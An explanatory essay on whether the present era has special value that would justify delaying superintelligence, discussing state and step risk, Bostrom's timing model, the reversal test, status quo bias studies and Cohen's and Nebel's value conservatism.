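# Whether the present period has special value that would justify delaying transformative technology

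## What the question asks

A transformative technology is one that would change human life at least as much as farming or industry did. The usual example today is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Some people hold that humanity should delay such a technology, or develop it slowly, because the present is worth keeping or is a good position from which to prepare. Others reply that the present is just the state humanity happens to be in, and that people will die during any delay.

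The debate over delaying technology is older than modern AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) traces the wish to slow development for the sake of survival at least as far back as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report of the Club of Rome, an international group of scholars and officials. Philosophers came to the subject by asking whether anyone has good reason to prefer what exists to what might replace it. Two people can agree that the present has special value and that humanity should delay, and still want quite different things, because "special value" and "delay" each have several meanings.

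### What "special value" can mean

The plainest meaning is that the present contains things worth keeping for their own sake, such as particular people, languages, forests or institutions. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". This bias applies even when something more valuable could replace what we have. On this reading, there would be something to regret in exchanging our world for a transformed one, even if the new one were better.

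A person may instead mean that people alive now are unusually well placed, either because they have great influence over the long-run future or because conditions favour careful preparation (a long peace, say, or governments that still function). The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines influence as how much expected good someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. By this definition, someone can be highly influential without changing anything. MacAskill imagines a person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but did not take it.

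The claim may instead be that some choices open now will later close. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A town can turn an old forest into a car park next year as easily as this year, but it cannot turn the car park back into an old forest.

A period can have any one of these features without the other two. For example, a small island people with no outside contact might have a language and music found nowhere else. Their century contains something worth keeping, but it gives nobody on the island influence over the long-run future, and no chance to make a large choice is about to end.

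During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a handful of officials in Washington and Moscow had enormous influence over what came after, but nobody would have wanted the standoff to last a day longer for its own sake. Prolonging it would not have preserved any options, and each further day brought another chance of war. Some writers see our whole era this way. MacAskill describes the "time of perils" view, named with a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is in a period of unusually high extinction risk. MacAskill adds that the view matters in practice because people can now do an unusual amount to reduce that risk. Someone who believes this has strong reason to act well during the perilous time, but the belief does not by itself justify making that time longer.

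A period can offer open choices without having the other kinds of special value. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer cannot turn the opportunity into expected good. If we add a famine, the period also has little worth keeping for its own sake. Descendants who understood the choice could still use it, provided nobody closes it off by accident first.

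Evidence that our time is influential does not show that it is worth prolonging, and being fond of existing things is no reason to think that anyone will choose better by waiting.

### What "the present" can mean

"The present" is just as ambiguous. It may refer to the particular people and things that now exist, to humanity's current level of technological know-how, or to the rate of change to which people have adapted.

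In a growing society, preserving the present rate of change soon becomes incompatible with preserving the present level of technology. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *This can't go on*, uses "Business As Usual" to describe the world most people remember, in which the economy grows by a few percent a year and change is noticeable but not overwhelming. At 2 percent a year, an economy is about seven times as large after a century, and at 3 percent about nineteen times. Keeping the present rate of change therefore leads to a very different technological level within a lifetime or two, while keeping the present level would require growth in what humanity can do to stop, which would itself be a sharp break with present life.

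Holding technology at a fixed level would not preserve the existing world. People would still die, languages would still lose their last speakers, and forests would still be cut down. A ban on superintelligence might protect some of what exists from one large threat, but conserving it would also take other work.

### State risk and step risk

Much of the argument for and against delay concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. To say anything exact about how such risk behaves over time, one needs the idea of a hazard rate: the chance per year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving from now until time T is

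S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

The integral is the area under the hazard curve, so a high rate for a short time can reduce the chance of survival as much as a low rate for a long time. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent, compared with about 90 percent at a tenth of a percent a year. If the rate never falls towards zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, however low the rate is.

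Only some dangers accumulate steadily in this way. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, comes from making a transition, and waiting beforehand does not by itself add to it. The entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

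State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon. Whether step risk favors hurrying or waiting depends on whether the step gets safer in the meantime. Most real decisions involve both. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year. A successful transition would end that risk, but attempting it today carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The delay therefore improves the overall chance of survival if it brings the step risk below roughly 9 percent, and otherwise makes it worse.

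### Never, later and slower

People who oppose building a technology now may want humanity never to build it, to build it later, or to go through the change more slowly. A good reason for one of these may not support another.

Suppose each dangerous invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe when someone develops it, whatever the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a society would then avoid the danger if it stagnated before reaching the invention, but would not reduce the danger by changing the date. Under this assumption, there is a case for never developing the invention but not for delaying it.

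The case for delaying a technology depends on its step risk falling over time. That tends to weaken the case for never launching it, since a risk that keeps falling may eventually be worth taking. In the timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it. State risk also counts against never launching. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a society that permanently halts its technology keeps the hazard rate it had when it stopped.

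Reasons for slowing a transition differ from reasons for postponing it. Someone may worry that laws, jobs and habits cannot keep up with abrupt change. A gradual transition that began tomorrow would address that worry, but a sudden one in 2080 would not. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction between an "advancement", which moves the whole course of history earlier by a set amount, and a "speed-up", which makes it run faster throughout. A postponement is the reverse of an advancement, and a slowdown is the reverse of a speed-up.

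Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether it is good to bring all progress forward depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity. The same reasoning makes even a simple delay hard to judge. If delaying progress by a year also delays the end by a year, humanity gains one more year much like this one. If the date of the end is fixed, humanity still gains that year but loses one at the end of its history, which might have been much better.

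In practice, it can be hard to tell a proposal to delay a technology from a proposal never to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they propose a global ban with no end date. Bostrom notes that they nonetheless seem to favour building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might help prepare for it.

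A delay can also become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. Bostrom compares the danger to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the swimmer plans to go in, waiting another day seems sensible, so the swim never happens. Bostrom thinks competition among many developers would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over when to proceed.

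### Roulette and surgery

Several writers have likened building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because a player who puts the revolver down walks away unharmed. He instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The risk of death during the operation is much higher, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health.

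Suppose a Russian roulette player and a surgical patient each face a one-in-six chance of immediate death. Those odds are absurd for the player but may be the best available to the patient, because the two differ in their baseline, meaning what happens to them if they decline. Unlike the player, the patient may also have reason to wait, since a more skilful surgeon could become available, although the disease will progress in the meantime.

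Bostrom claims that humanity's baseline resembles the patient's. About 170,000 people die every day, and the world faces some existential risk even without superintelligence. Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. But whether the analogy fits depends on who the patient represents. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we choose (Bostrom's version includes only people already alive). On an impersonal view, people whose existence depends on our choices count too.

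The analogy fits existing people fairly well. Bostrom puts their average remaining life at about 40 years, which corresponds to a risk of death of roughly 1 in 40 a year. Humanity's natural risk of extinction is far lower, at less than 1 in 870,000 a year according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Human inventions add to that risk, possibly by a great deal, and nobody knows the total. But the mortality of its members doesn't make a species terminally ill, because it replaces those who die. Someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks the other existential risks are low can reasonably find the roulette analogy more accurate.

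A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that the paper states the surgery analogy without qualification, when it holds only for readers who share some contestable assumptions. That seems a fair criticism of the wording. But the paper does announce its person-affecting stance in the abstract, and Bostrom wrote in a note to forum readers that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors.

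### Where the positions part

One position is that people favour the present only because it is what they have. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks for this by asking someone who rejects a change in one direction about the opposite change. Cohen and other value conservatives answer that existing things deserve some protection as the particular things they are. Parfit held that "we live during the hinge of history", a time of unusually great influence over the long-run future, though MacAskill thinks this quite unlikely on his own reading of the claim. Others would wait because people who know more will choose better. Opponents of any delay argue that people would die who would otherwise have been saved.

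Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whose interests count, since a delay that is ruinous for an eighty-year-old may be trivial compared with millions of years of possible human history. The second is whether anyone can preserve present conditions, or whether a world that tried to would gradually get worse. The third is whether a later transition would be safer, which depends on what people would do with the extra time.

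## The argument that the present is only the default

Today's level of technology is as far as inventors have got by now, and nobody chose it. Anyone who thinks this level is about right and worth keeping therefore needs to explain why. People in 1850 and 1950 could have thought the same about their own levels. At most a few of these generations can have lived at the best level, and it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one of them.

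Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed this idea most carefully in *The Reversal Test*, although their subject was human intelligence. They imagined a safe and affordable genetic treatment that makes people more intelligent, and asked whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can answer that rigorously, because it requires guessing what would happen and how good it would be. People therefore rely on intuition, and Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias distorts it. They define this bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, so preferring the present for a good reason does not count.

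### Evidence for the bias

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord cite, students filled in a questionnaire and were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward. Anyone could then swap by raising a card. About half the students should have received the reward they liked less, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had.

Bostrom and Ord do not rely heavily on this result, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and acting on fondness is not irrational, whatever caused it. They think emotional attachment is less likely to explain the results of two other studies, one about investments and one about electricity.

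In the investment study, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*) gave 486 unpaid students a series of hypothetical decisions. One was how to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle, with a choice of a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited money. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. The share of students who chose municipal bonds was 47 percent when the bonds were the existing investment, 32 percent when there was no existing investment, and 21 percent when the money was already in another investment.

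Bostrom and Ord illustrate the study with a different version, in which the heir already holds the moderate-risk company, and report that an option became much more popular when it was the status quo. For that company, the three figures were close, at 39, 32 and 29 percent. Only 18 students saw it as the existing investment, and the difference could easily be chance.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a stronger pattern when they fitted a line to the pooled results from all their questions. If a share N of people choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N choose it when another option is. An option that half of people would choose under neutral wording therefore gets about 59 percent as the status quo. The bias was weaker when people already had a strong preference.

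More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in a preregistered study with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. They judged that the original study had been too small to give consistent estimates. The bias was clearest when participants divided a road-safety budget. It also appeared when they chose between college jobs and between investments, though several comparisons fell short of statistical significance, including both for the moderate-risk company. There was little sign of it when participants chose the colour of a car they had ordered, whereas Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found it for all four colours.

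Xiao and colleagues suggest that the colour question differs from the job question because the buyer can change the choice just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what will arrive. Moving to a job at another college involves costs and uncertainties that the job question didn't rule out. If Xiao and colleagues are right, some of the apparent bias is a sensible response to costs that people assumed. That slightly weakens the evidence for Bostrom and Ord, whose argument needs a bias that remains when people have no good reason to stay put.

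The electricity study was a survey by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo. Californian customers ranked six combinations of price and reliability, one of which was the service they already had. Some had much more reliable service than the rest. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent preferred their own combination and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent preferred their own and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one. The result is more impressive than answers to a hypothetical question about a great-uncle, because these people were judging a service they used. But households were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A household used to power cuts may have bought a generator, or learned to manage without one, so that better service really is worth less to it.

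Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, probably explains part of this. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die, although the outcome is the same. Any large change brings both gains and losses, so someone who gives the losses extra weight will reject some changes that are good on balance.

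The closest evidence about technology comes from *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 participants. One study varied the stated age of an unfamiliar technology, and participants judged it more favourably when they believed it was invented before they were born. In the other three, participants' attitudes to real technologies depended strongly on how old they had been when each one was invented. The study that varied the stated age is better evidence, because real technologies that have lasted may have earned their reputation. It suggests that people's sense of a normal amount of technology depends partly on when they were born, though any particular worry about a new technology may still be correct.

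### The reversal test

These studies make it likely that the bias is common, but they cannot show that a given person who opposes a given change is biased. Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test for that purpose.

Most people who think that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall will also deny that lowering it would be good. They are then committed to the view that today's average is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in any direction would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord hold that these opponents must then explain why this should be so. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

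The reasoning depends on local optima being rare. Picture a graph of how well things go at each level of some quantity, drawn as a hilly line. There are only a few hilltops. Almost every other point is on a slope, where one direction leads up and the other leads down. In symbols, let V(x) be how well things go at level x, and let x₀ be the present level. For a small change h,

V(x₀ + h) − V(x₀) ≈ h · V′(x₀),

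where V′(x₀) is the slope at the present level. Unless the slope is zero, the right-hand side switches sign when h does. So if a small increase would make things worse, an equally small decrease should make them better. A person who rejects both is claiming that the slope happens to be zero exactly where we are.

Bostrom and Ord found a real example in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council had many worries about using medicine to lengthen human life. It briefly wondered whether lives were already too long, then said it did not want to shorten them and moved on. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have explained why the present lifespan is the right one.

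Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks parents should be open to children they did not design, and seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over how their children turn out. He would therefore welcome a reduction in that influence, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of bias.

### The poisoned water

In the double reversal test, a hypothetical chemical gets into the water supply, nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. Everyone will then become cleverer than people were before the poisoning, because the therapy will still be working. Should they poison the water again to stay as they are?

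Poisoning the water would be absurd. But without it, people end up exactly where they would have been if they had taken the therapy and there had never been any poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking the therapy would have been good in that case too.

The story separates two meanings of "the status quo" that people usually combine. One is the current level of intelligence, which the therapy protects when the poison arrives. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which at the end of the story is a rise in intelligence. Bostrom and Ord think the double test is stronger than the simple one because anyone who refuses to poison the water has already weighed the risks and drawbacks of being more intelligent.

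That is true of the burdens of living at the new level, such as rewriting school courses, but not of any danger in the treatment itself, which is over by the time the second question comes up. Suppose the poison would make things worse by 10, the enhancement would make them better by 2, and the treatment carries risks equivalent to a loss of 5. With the poison in the water, people should take the treatment, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. Once the poison has gone, they should keep the enhancement, which is now worth 2 at no further risk. But if there had never been any poison, they should have refused the treatment, since they would have risked 5 to gain 2. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by making their therapy safe. Someone who used the double test to support building superintelligence could not assume it was safe, because the step risk is the point in dispute.

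### Going back to 1950

Bostrom and Ord say that their test applies in principle to any quantity that varies continuously, but they do not apply it to technological progress as a whole, so what follows is only an illustration. Someone might oppose going beyond today's technology because they think the consequences would be bad on balance. That person would probably not welcome a return to the technology of 1950, if only because there was no polio vaccine. But a return would also be miserable simply because people would have to dismantle so much of what they now depend on, so it is fairer to ask whether it would have been better if technology had stopped in 1950.

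A few people will say that technological development should have stopped in 1950, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb. That position is consistent if they think nothing since has made up for the bomb. Everyone else who favors stopping now has to explain why it would have been a mistake then. Saying that life is good today isn't enough, because plenty of people could have said the same in 1950. They could instead show that the technologies ahead are more dangerous than those of the past seventy-odd years, but that is a claim about risk and needs evidence about those technologies.

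The result also depends on which quantity one chooses. If it is the speed of progress, people who want AI to develop more slowly pass the test, because they reject going faster and welcome going slower. But some opponents of delay say that slowing progress would be harmful and also don't want governments to speed it up. They are open to suspicion of bias because they treat the current speed as the best one, although nobody chose it, just as nobody chose the current level.

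### Four ways to meet the burden

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify rejecting a change in both directions, and argue that none works for intelligence. These justifications could still work for technology.

An appeal to evolution works for some features of the body. If a larger or smaller heart had suited human beings better, natural selection would probably have produced one. The argument is weaker for intelligence, partly because modern life makes new demands on it and partly because a bigger brain used to require food that people could not spare. It is also weaker for happiness, which evolution does not select for. It is even weaker for technology, because no comparable process has been holding technology at its present level. If anything, the argument favors an earlier level of technology, to which our bodies might be better suited. A sweet tooth, for example, helped our ancestors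 when food was scarce but harms people who can easily buy chocolate.

Transition costs are a better reason to keep the status quo. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement, even though the metric system is superior, because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord also accept that there may be no point in making everyone four inches taller, given the size of our doors and cars. For increases in intelligence, they reply that a one-time cost brings a permanent benefit. The same reply applies to a new technology, as long as society gets through the change intact. Transition costs are therefore a stronger reason to slow the change than to stay at the present level for good.

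The argument from risk carries over best. One can accept that the present is far from ideal and still leave it alone, if the possible losses from changing it are much greater than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty includes good surprises as well as bad ones, and favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could never have foreseen literature or music. But the example can also support caution, because *Australopithecus* is extinct and those who benefited were a different kind of creature.

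Bostrom and Ord also point out that greater intelligence could protect humanity from pandemics and from threats it does not yet understand. Anyone who opposes superintelligence because of its risks should also count the risks of going without it. If the risks of superintelligence are still larger, the opponent has met the burden, and it doesn't matter that the present is only a default.

The remaining argument is that, on a person-affecting view, there may be no reason to replace existing people with cleverer ones, however good the cleverer people's lives would be. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would themselves gain from modest enhancement. They admit that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but add that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. Whether the argument favours or opposes a transformative technology depends on what the technology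 would do. On this view, existing people have a strong reason to want a cure for the diseases that will otherwise kill them, but no reason to want a splendid civilisation of their successors.

### Criticisms of the test

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs a revised definition and a clearer description of the burden it imposes. He also argues that opponents of enhancement can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

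The burden needs clarifying. The definition requires opponents to explain why changing the quantity could not improve our position. Yet Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as an answer, and someone who gives that answer may agree that a different level would be better. They also treat failure to meet the burden inconsistently, first as a reason for suspicion and later as enough to conclude that "the indictment of status quo bias stands". Suspicion seems the right response, since people can have good reasons that they are slow to put into words.

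A defender of the argument can accept most of this. The burden remains even if there is another way to meet it, and Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the test's usefulness varies from case to case. Cohen and the philosopher Jacob Nebel offer a further answer to the argument, which is that it can be reasonable to favour valuable things because they already exist.

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann rejects the approach altogether. He objects to debates in which people first suppose that a technology is possible and soon treat it as on its way. He accepts that if anyone could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder, but he thinks it unfair to accuse people of complicity in murder because they doubt that the research will succeed.

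Nordmann accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. They can reply that they discuss several ways to reject both, even if they think these fail for intelligence. Nordmann concedes that the objection does not apply straightforwardly to the double test.

Nordmann also complains that the test reverses the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence, but here the people who decline to prepare for an unknown future have to justify themselves. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when they do not get it, want equal treatment for their own doctrine. The comparison seems unfair. Someone who says that both more and less intelligence would be bad has made a surprising claim, and it is reasonable to ask for an argument. The test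 does not apply to people who merely have more urgent things to worry about, since they have not made that claim.

Nordmann has a stronger case if the question is who must justify an action. A company that wants to build something that could affect everyone should have to justify doing so, and the reversal test does not remove that duty. Bostrom and Ord judge only consequences, and leave open whether moral rules forbid some actions even when the results would be good.

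Nordmann treated Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines by 2050 as another case of an incredible future crowding out the present, an example that has aged badly. But the same pages contain what seems to me the best objection to using the test on technology, which is that a human being is not a collection of separate quantities to adjust one at a time, and neither is technology. Someone can want more vaccines and fewer hydrogen bombs, and a question about returning to 1950 lumps the two together. The reasoning about slopes still holds along any single direction, but one has to know what the opposite direction is. The opposite of raising intelligence is lowering it, while it is hard to say what the opposite of building superintelligence would be. Giving up computers is one candidate, but people could object to that for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

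### Large steps and steps that nobody can undo

The test is also weaker when the change is as great as superintelligence, because going back and going forward may not be equally reversible. If humanity went back to the technology of 1950 and kept its libraries, it could return to the present, but it might have no way back from superintelligence. A person can therefore reject going back because it would be a loss, and reject going forward for now because it would end the chance to choose again with better information. Neither judgement implies that the present is a local optimum. The double test is also weaker here, because refusing to reverse a change means little if nobody could reverse it.

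A defender may reply that this restates the argument from risk, and that it justifies waiting only if people learn something in the meantime. That seems right, but it also means that someone who defends delay on these grounds has given the kind of reason the test requires.

The test also tends to be less decisive when the proposed change is very large, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a note. It would be a coincidence if the present were exactly at a local optimum, but much less of a coincidence if there were one somewhere between the present and a distant alternative.

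Suppose a change of h units in technology alters how well things go by 20h − h². The best level is then 10 units above the present one. A step of 5 units gains 75, and a step of 10 gains 100. A jump of 30 units goes far past the best level and loses 300, and any step backwards also makes things worse. Someone is therefore right to reject both the jump and a step backwards, even though the present is a long way from the best level.

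The natural response is to divide the jump into small steps and apply the test at each one, but this helps only if people can take the steps separately and look around after each. In the example, they would go forward ten units and then stop. Bostrom and Ord similarly imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy, and ask when anyone would want the series to end. If the technology arrives as a single jump, people could know that a small step would have been an improvement and still not know whether to make the jump.

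The test puts the burden of proof on defenders of the present level, who can meet it by pointing to a specific danger. It does not show that change would be good, because a biased person may still oppose something that really is dangerous. If today's level is not a local optimum, it follows only that a small change in one direction or the other would help, so someone who fails the test could consistently conclude that the level in 1950 was better.

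## The argument that what already exists deserves to be kept

A mother who would not exchange her son for a slightly kinder and cleverer boy wants to keep him because he is her son, not because she thinks he is the best child anyone could have. The reversal test doesn't apply to her preference, because it is an objection to treating the present as the best point on a scale.

Value conservatism extends a weaker form of her attitude to valuable things in general, even those that something better could replace. A value conservative can admit that nobody chose the present and still have a reason to keep what is in it.

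### Cohen's three grounds

Cohen, the best-known defender of this view, was a socialist who thought that political conservatism preserved injustice. But he held strongly conservative opinions for decades on matters other than justice, and he gave three reasons for them.

Cohen spent the most time on what he called particular value. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue to cast a slightly better one. If the museum does so without regret, he thinks it has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. It makes no sense to decide to cherish something only until a better thing comes along, though one can decide to value it on those terms.

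The reason is not absolute. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, puts the idea in symbols. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets because it exists. Then one should replace x only if

y − x > Δ(x).

If an old statue is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 10 because it already exists, a new statue worth 105 is not good enough to replace it, but one worth 120 is. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up some value to keep the valuable things that already exist. Even when they accept a replacement, they still have reason to regret losing the original.

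His second ground is personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to someone. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suspect that personal value explains much of what Cohen attributed to his first ground. They imagine that Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used the same rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Most of us would want to keep *David*. But suppose he had just finished *Eve*, from leftover material, and at once thought of a better sculpture that would require destroying it. The case for keeping *Eve* is much weaker, although it exists and is beautiful, because we don't have a history with it as we do with *David*.

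If shared history is a reason to keep something, conservatism gives more protection to old things that have survived than to things distinctive of the present. A medieval cathedral has centuries of shared history, while the smartphone has about two decades.

The remaining reason to keep what exists is that people should accept some things as given. Cohen imagined a man who keeps replacing parts of his body and brain with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. He found the desire for mastery over everything repugnant, but said little about why because he thought the subject too deep for that essay.

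This argument seems to apply most directly to superintelligence, which could bring far more of the world under someone's control. But the objection is to an attitude, and people could have the power to reshape everything without wanting to use it. If the power itself is the problem, it will be no less of a problem in 2080, so the argument supports refusing the technology or restraining its use but gives little reason to postpone it.

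### When favouring the status quo is rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, whether or not there is a good reason for the preference. The paper opens with the example of New Coke, which replaced Coca-Cola's existing drink in 1985. New Coke had done much better in blind taste tests, but customers objected to losing the old drink, and the company later brought it back.

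New Coke may not be one of the rational cases. Nebel admits in a note that the original drink was probably not valuable for its own sake, although some customers may have seen it as part of their culture or been personally attached to it.

Many economists assume that no preference is irrational simply because of what it is a preference for, yet they also regard status quo bias as irrational. Nebel thinks these views are inconsistent. People show the bias even when they know as much about the alternative as about what they have, which counts against the reply that a well-informed person would not have it. Nor can economists easily object that the bias is arbitrary, because favouring what exists now is no more arbitrary than favouring what is good for oneself, which they readily accept.

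To find out when the bias is unreasonable, Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The signs would change overnight, and drivers would wake up with memories of driving on the right. It would be odd for Parliament to refuse, because driving on the left seems to have no feature that makes it worth keeping for its own sake.

In the biblical story of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however fine the new ones are. Nebel concludes that it is rational to favour the status quo when we do so because a change would destroy something valuable.

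This gives opponents of enhancement what Nebel calls a partial rescue from the reversal test. They can say that either raising or lowering human intelligence would damage existing ways of life, so there is some reason to reject both. Cohen claimed that the test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord asked only about the value of consequences. Nebel disagrees, as do Pugh and colleagues. Cohen's principle does favour the status quo, and the question is whether it does so for a good reason.

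Someone who wants neither the technology of 1950 nor superintelligence can give the same answer, since either change would destroy things that people now cherish. But people in 1950 could have given it too. Bader shows that the principle favors whatever exists after each change. Suppose the old statue is worth 100, its rival is worth 105, and whichever exists is worth an extra 10. Today the old statue is worth more, by 110 to 105. If someone swaps them anyway, the new one is worth more, by 115 to 100, and people who opposed the swap now have reason to be glad of it. In the same way, a conservative born after a transformation could defend the transformed world against a return to ours. Each generation may have a real reason to keep what it has, but that reason isn't special to our period.

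### Why existence should matter

Cohen's attitude is easier to share than to explain. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations. They give reasons to protect different things, so anyone who uses value conservatism to argue against a technology has to say which explanation they accept.

Nebel calls Cohen's own version existential conservatism. It holds that anything valuable for its own sake gives us reason to keep it once it exists. One problem is that some valuable things, such as sandcastles, are meant to be temporary, and nobody has reason to make them last for ever. A pleasant sensation is also good in itself, but there is no reason to keep it if a slightly better one is available. The principle also has trouble with lost things that could be recovered. Suppose scholars could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* only by destroying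 a later forgery that had some merit. Most conservatives would want the original, but existential conservatism gives them a reason to keep the forgery and no reason to recover the original.

Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, starts from the person who values something. Valuing something partly means being attached to it, and people cannot be attached to a replacement that does not exist yet. This explains why losing an old friend hurts even if a new friend would be just as good. But the view seems to leave out too much. Nebel doesn't value opera but still thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear. There also seems to be reason to protect a wilderness that no human has ever seen.

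Nebel therefore suggests object-affecting conservatism, the view that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to keep it when continuing to exist is good for it. A replacement does not make up for the loss, because the replacement would not have been worse off if it had never existed. The view fits people very well, but it fits statues only if things can go well or badly for a statue. Many philosophers would deny this. Nebel is inclined to accept it but does not insist on it.

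In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) objects that Nebel's proposal also fails to explain why one would destroy a worthy replacement to get the original back. On Quigley's account, people get attached to whatever makes up their lives, and breaking the attachment hurts them. This explains why the wish to restore a lost thing is strong at first and fades over the years. It also implies that attachment is sometimes a reason to create something new, since someone who has spent years designing a dream house can be attached to it before it is built.

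Other philosophers question whether Cohen's examples support his principle. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that theories with no conservative element can explain the examples equally well, but that a different case does support Cohen. The case compares two histories without beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until it is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad for some reason other than reducing how long the thing exists. Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but doubts that it explains ordinary conservatism. Cohen said that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but a person who is indifferent between the two histories does not seem insane.

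*Warrants to conserve* (2021) makes a more modest proposal, which does not rely on a general bias towards the status quo. On this view, certain features of a thing, or the value they give it, are the reason to conserve it. Someone using this argument against a new technology would have to name the things it threatens and say what is valuable about each.

### How strong the reason is

Cohen declined to say how much weight the value of existing things should have against other values. In a draft of his essay, he compared his work to listing the ingredients of a cake without giving the proportions. Harry (2007) replied in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, that weighing values against each other is also a philosopher's job, and that people deciding what to do need that kind of result. The philosopher Tom Hurka commented that philosophers often make rough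 comparisons between values but seldom exact ones, and that Cohen might be right if he meant only exact comparisons.

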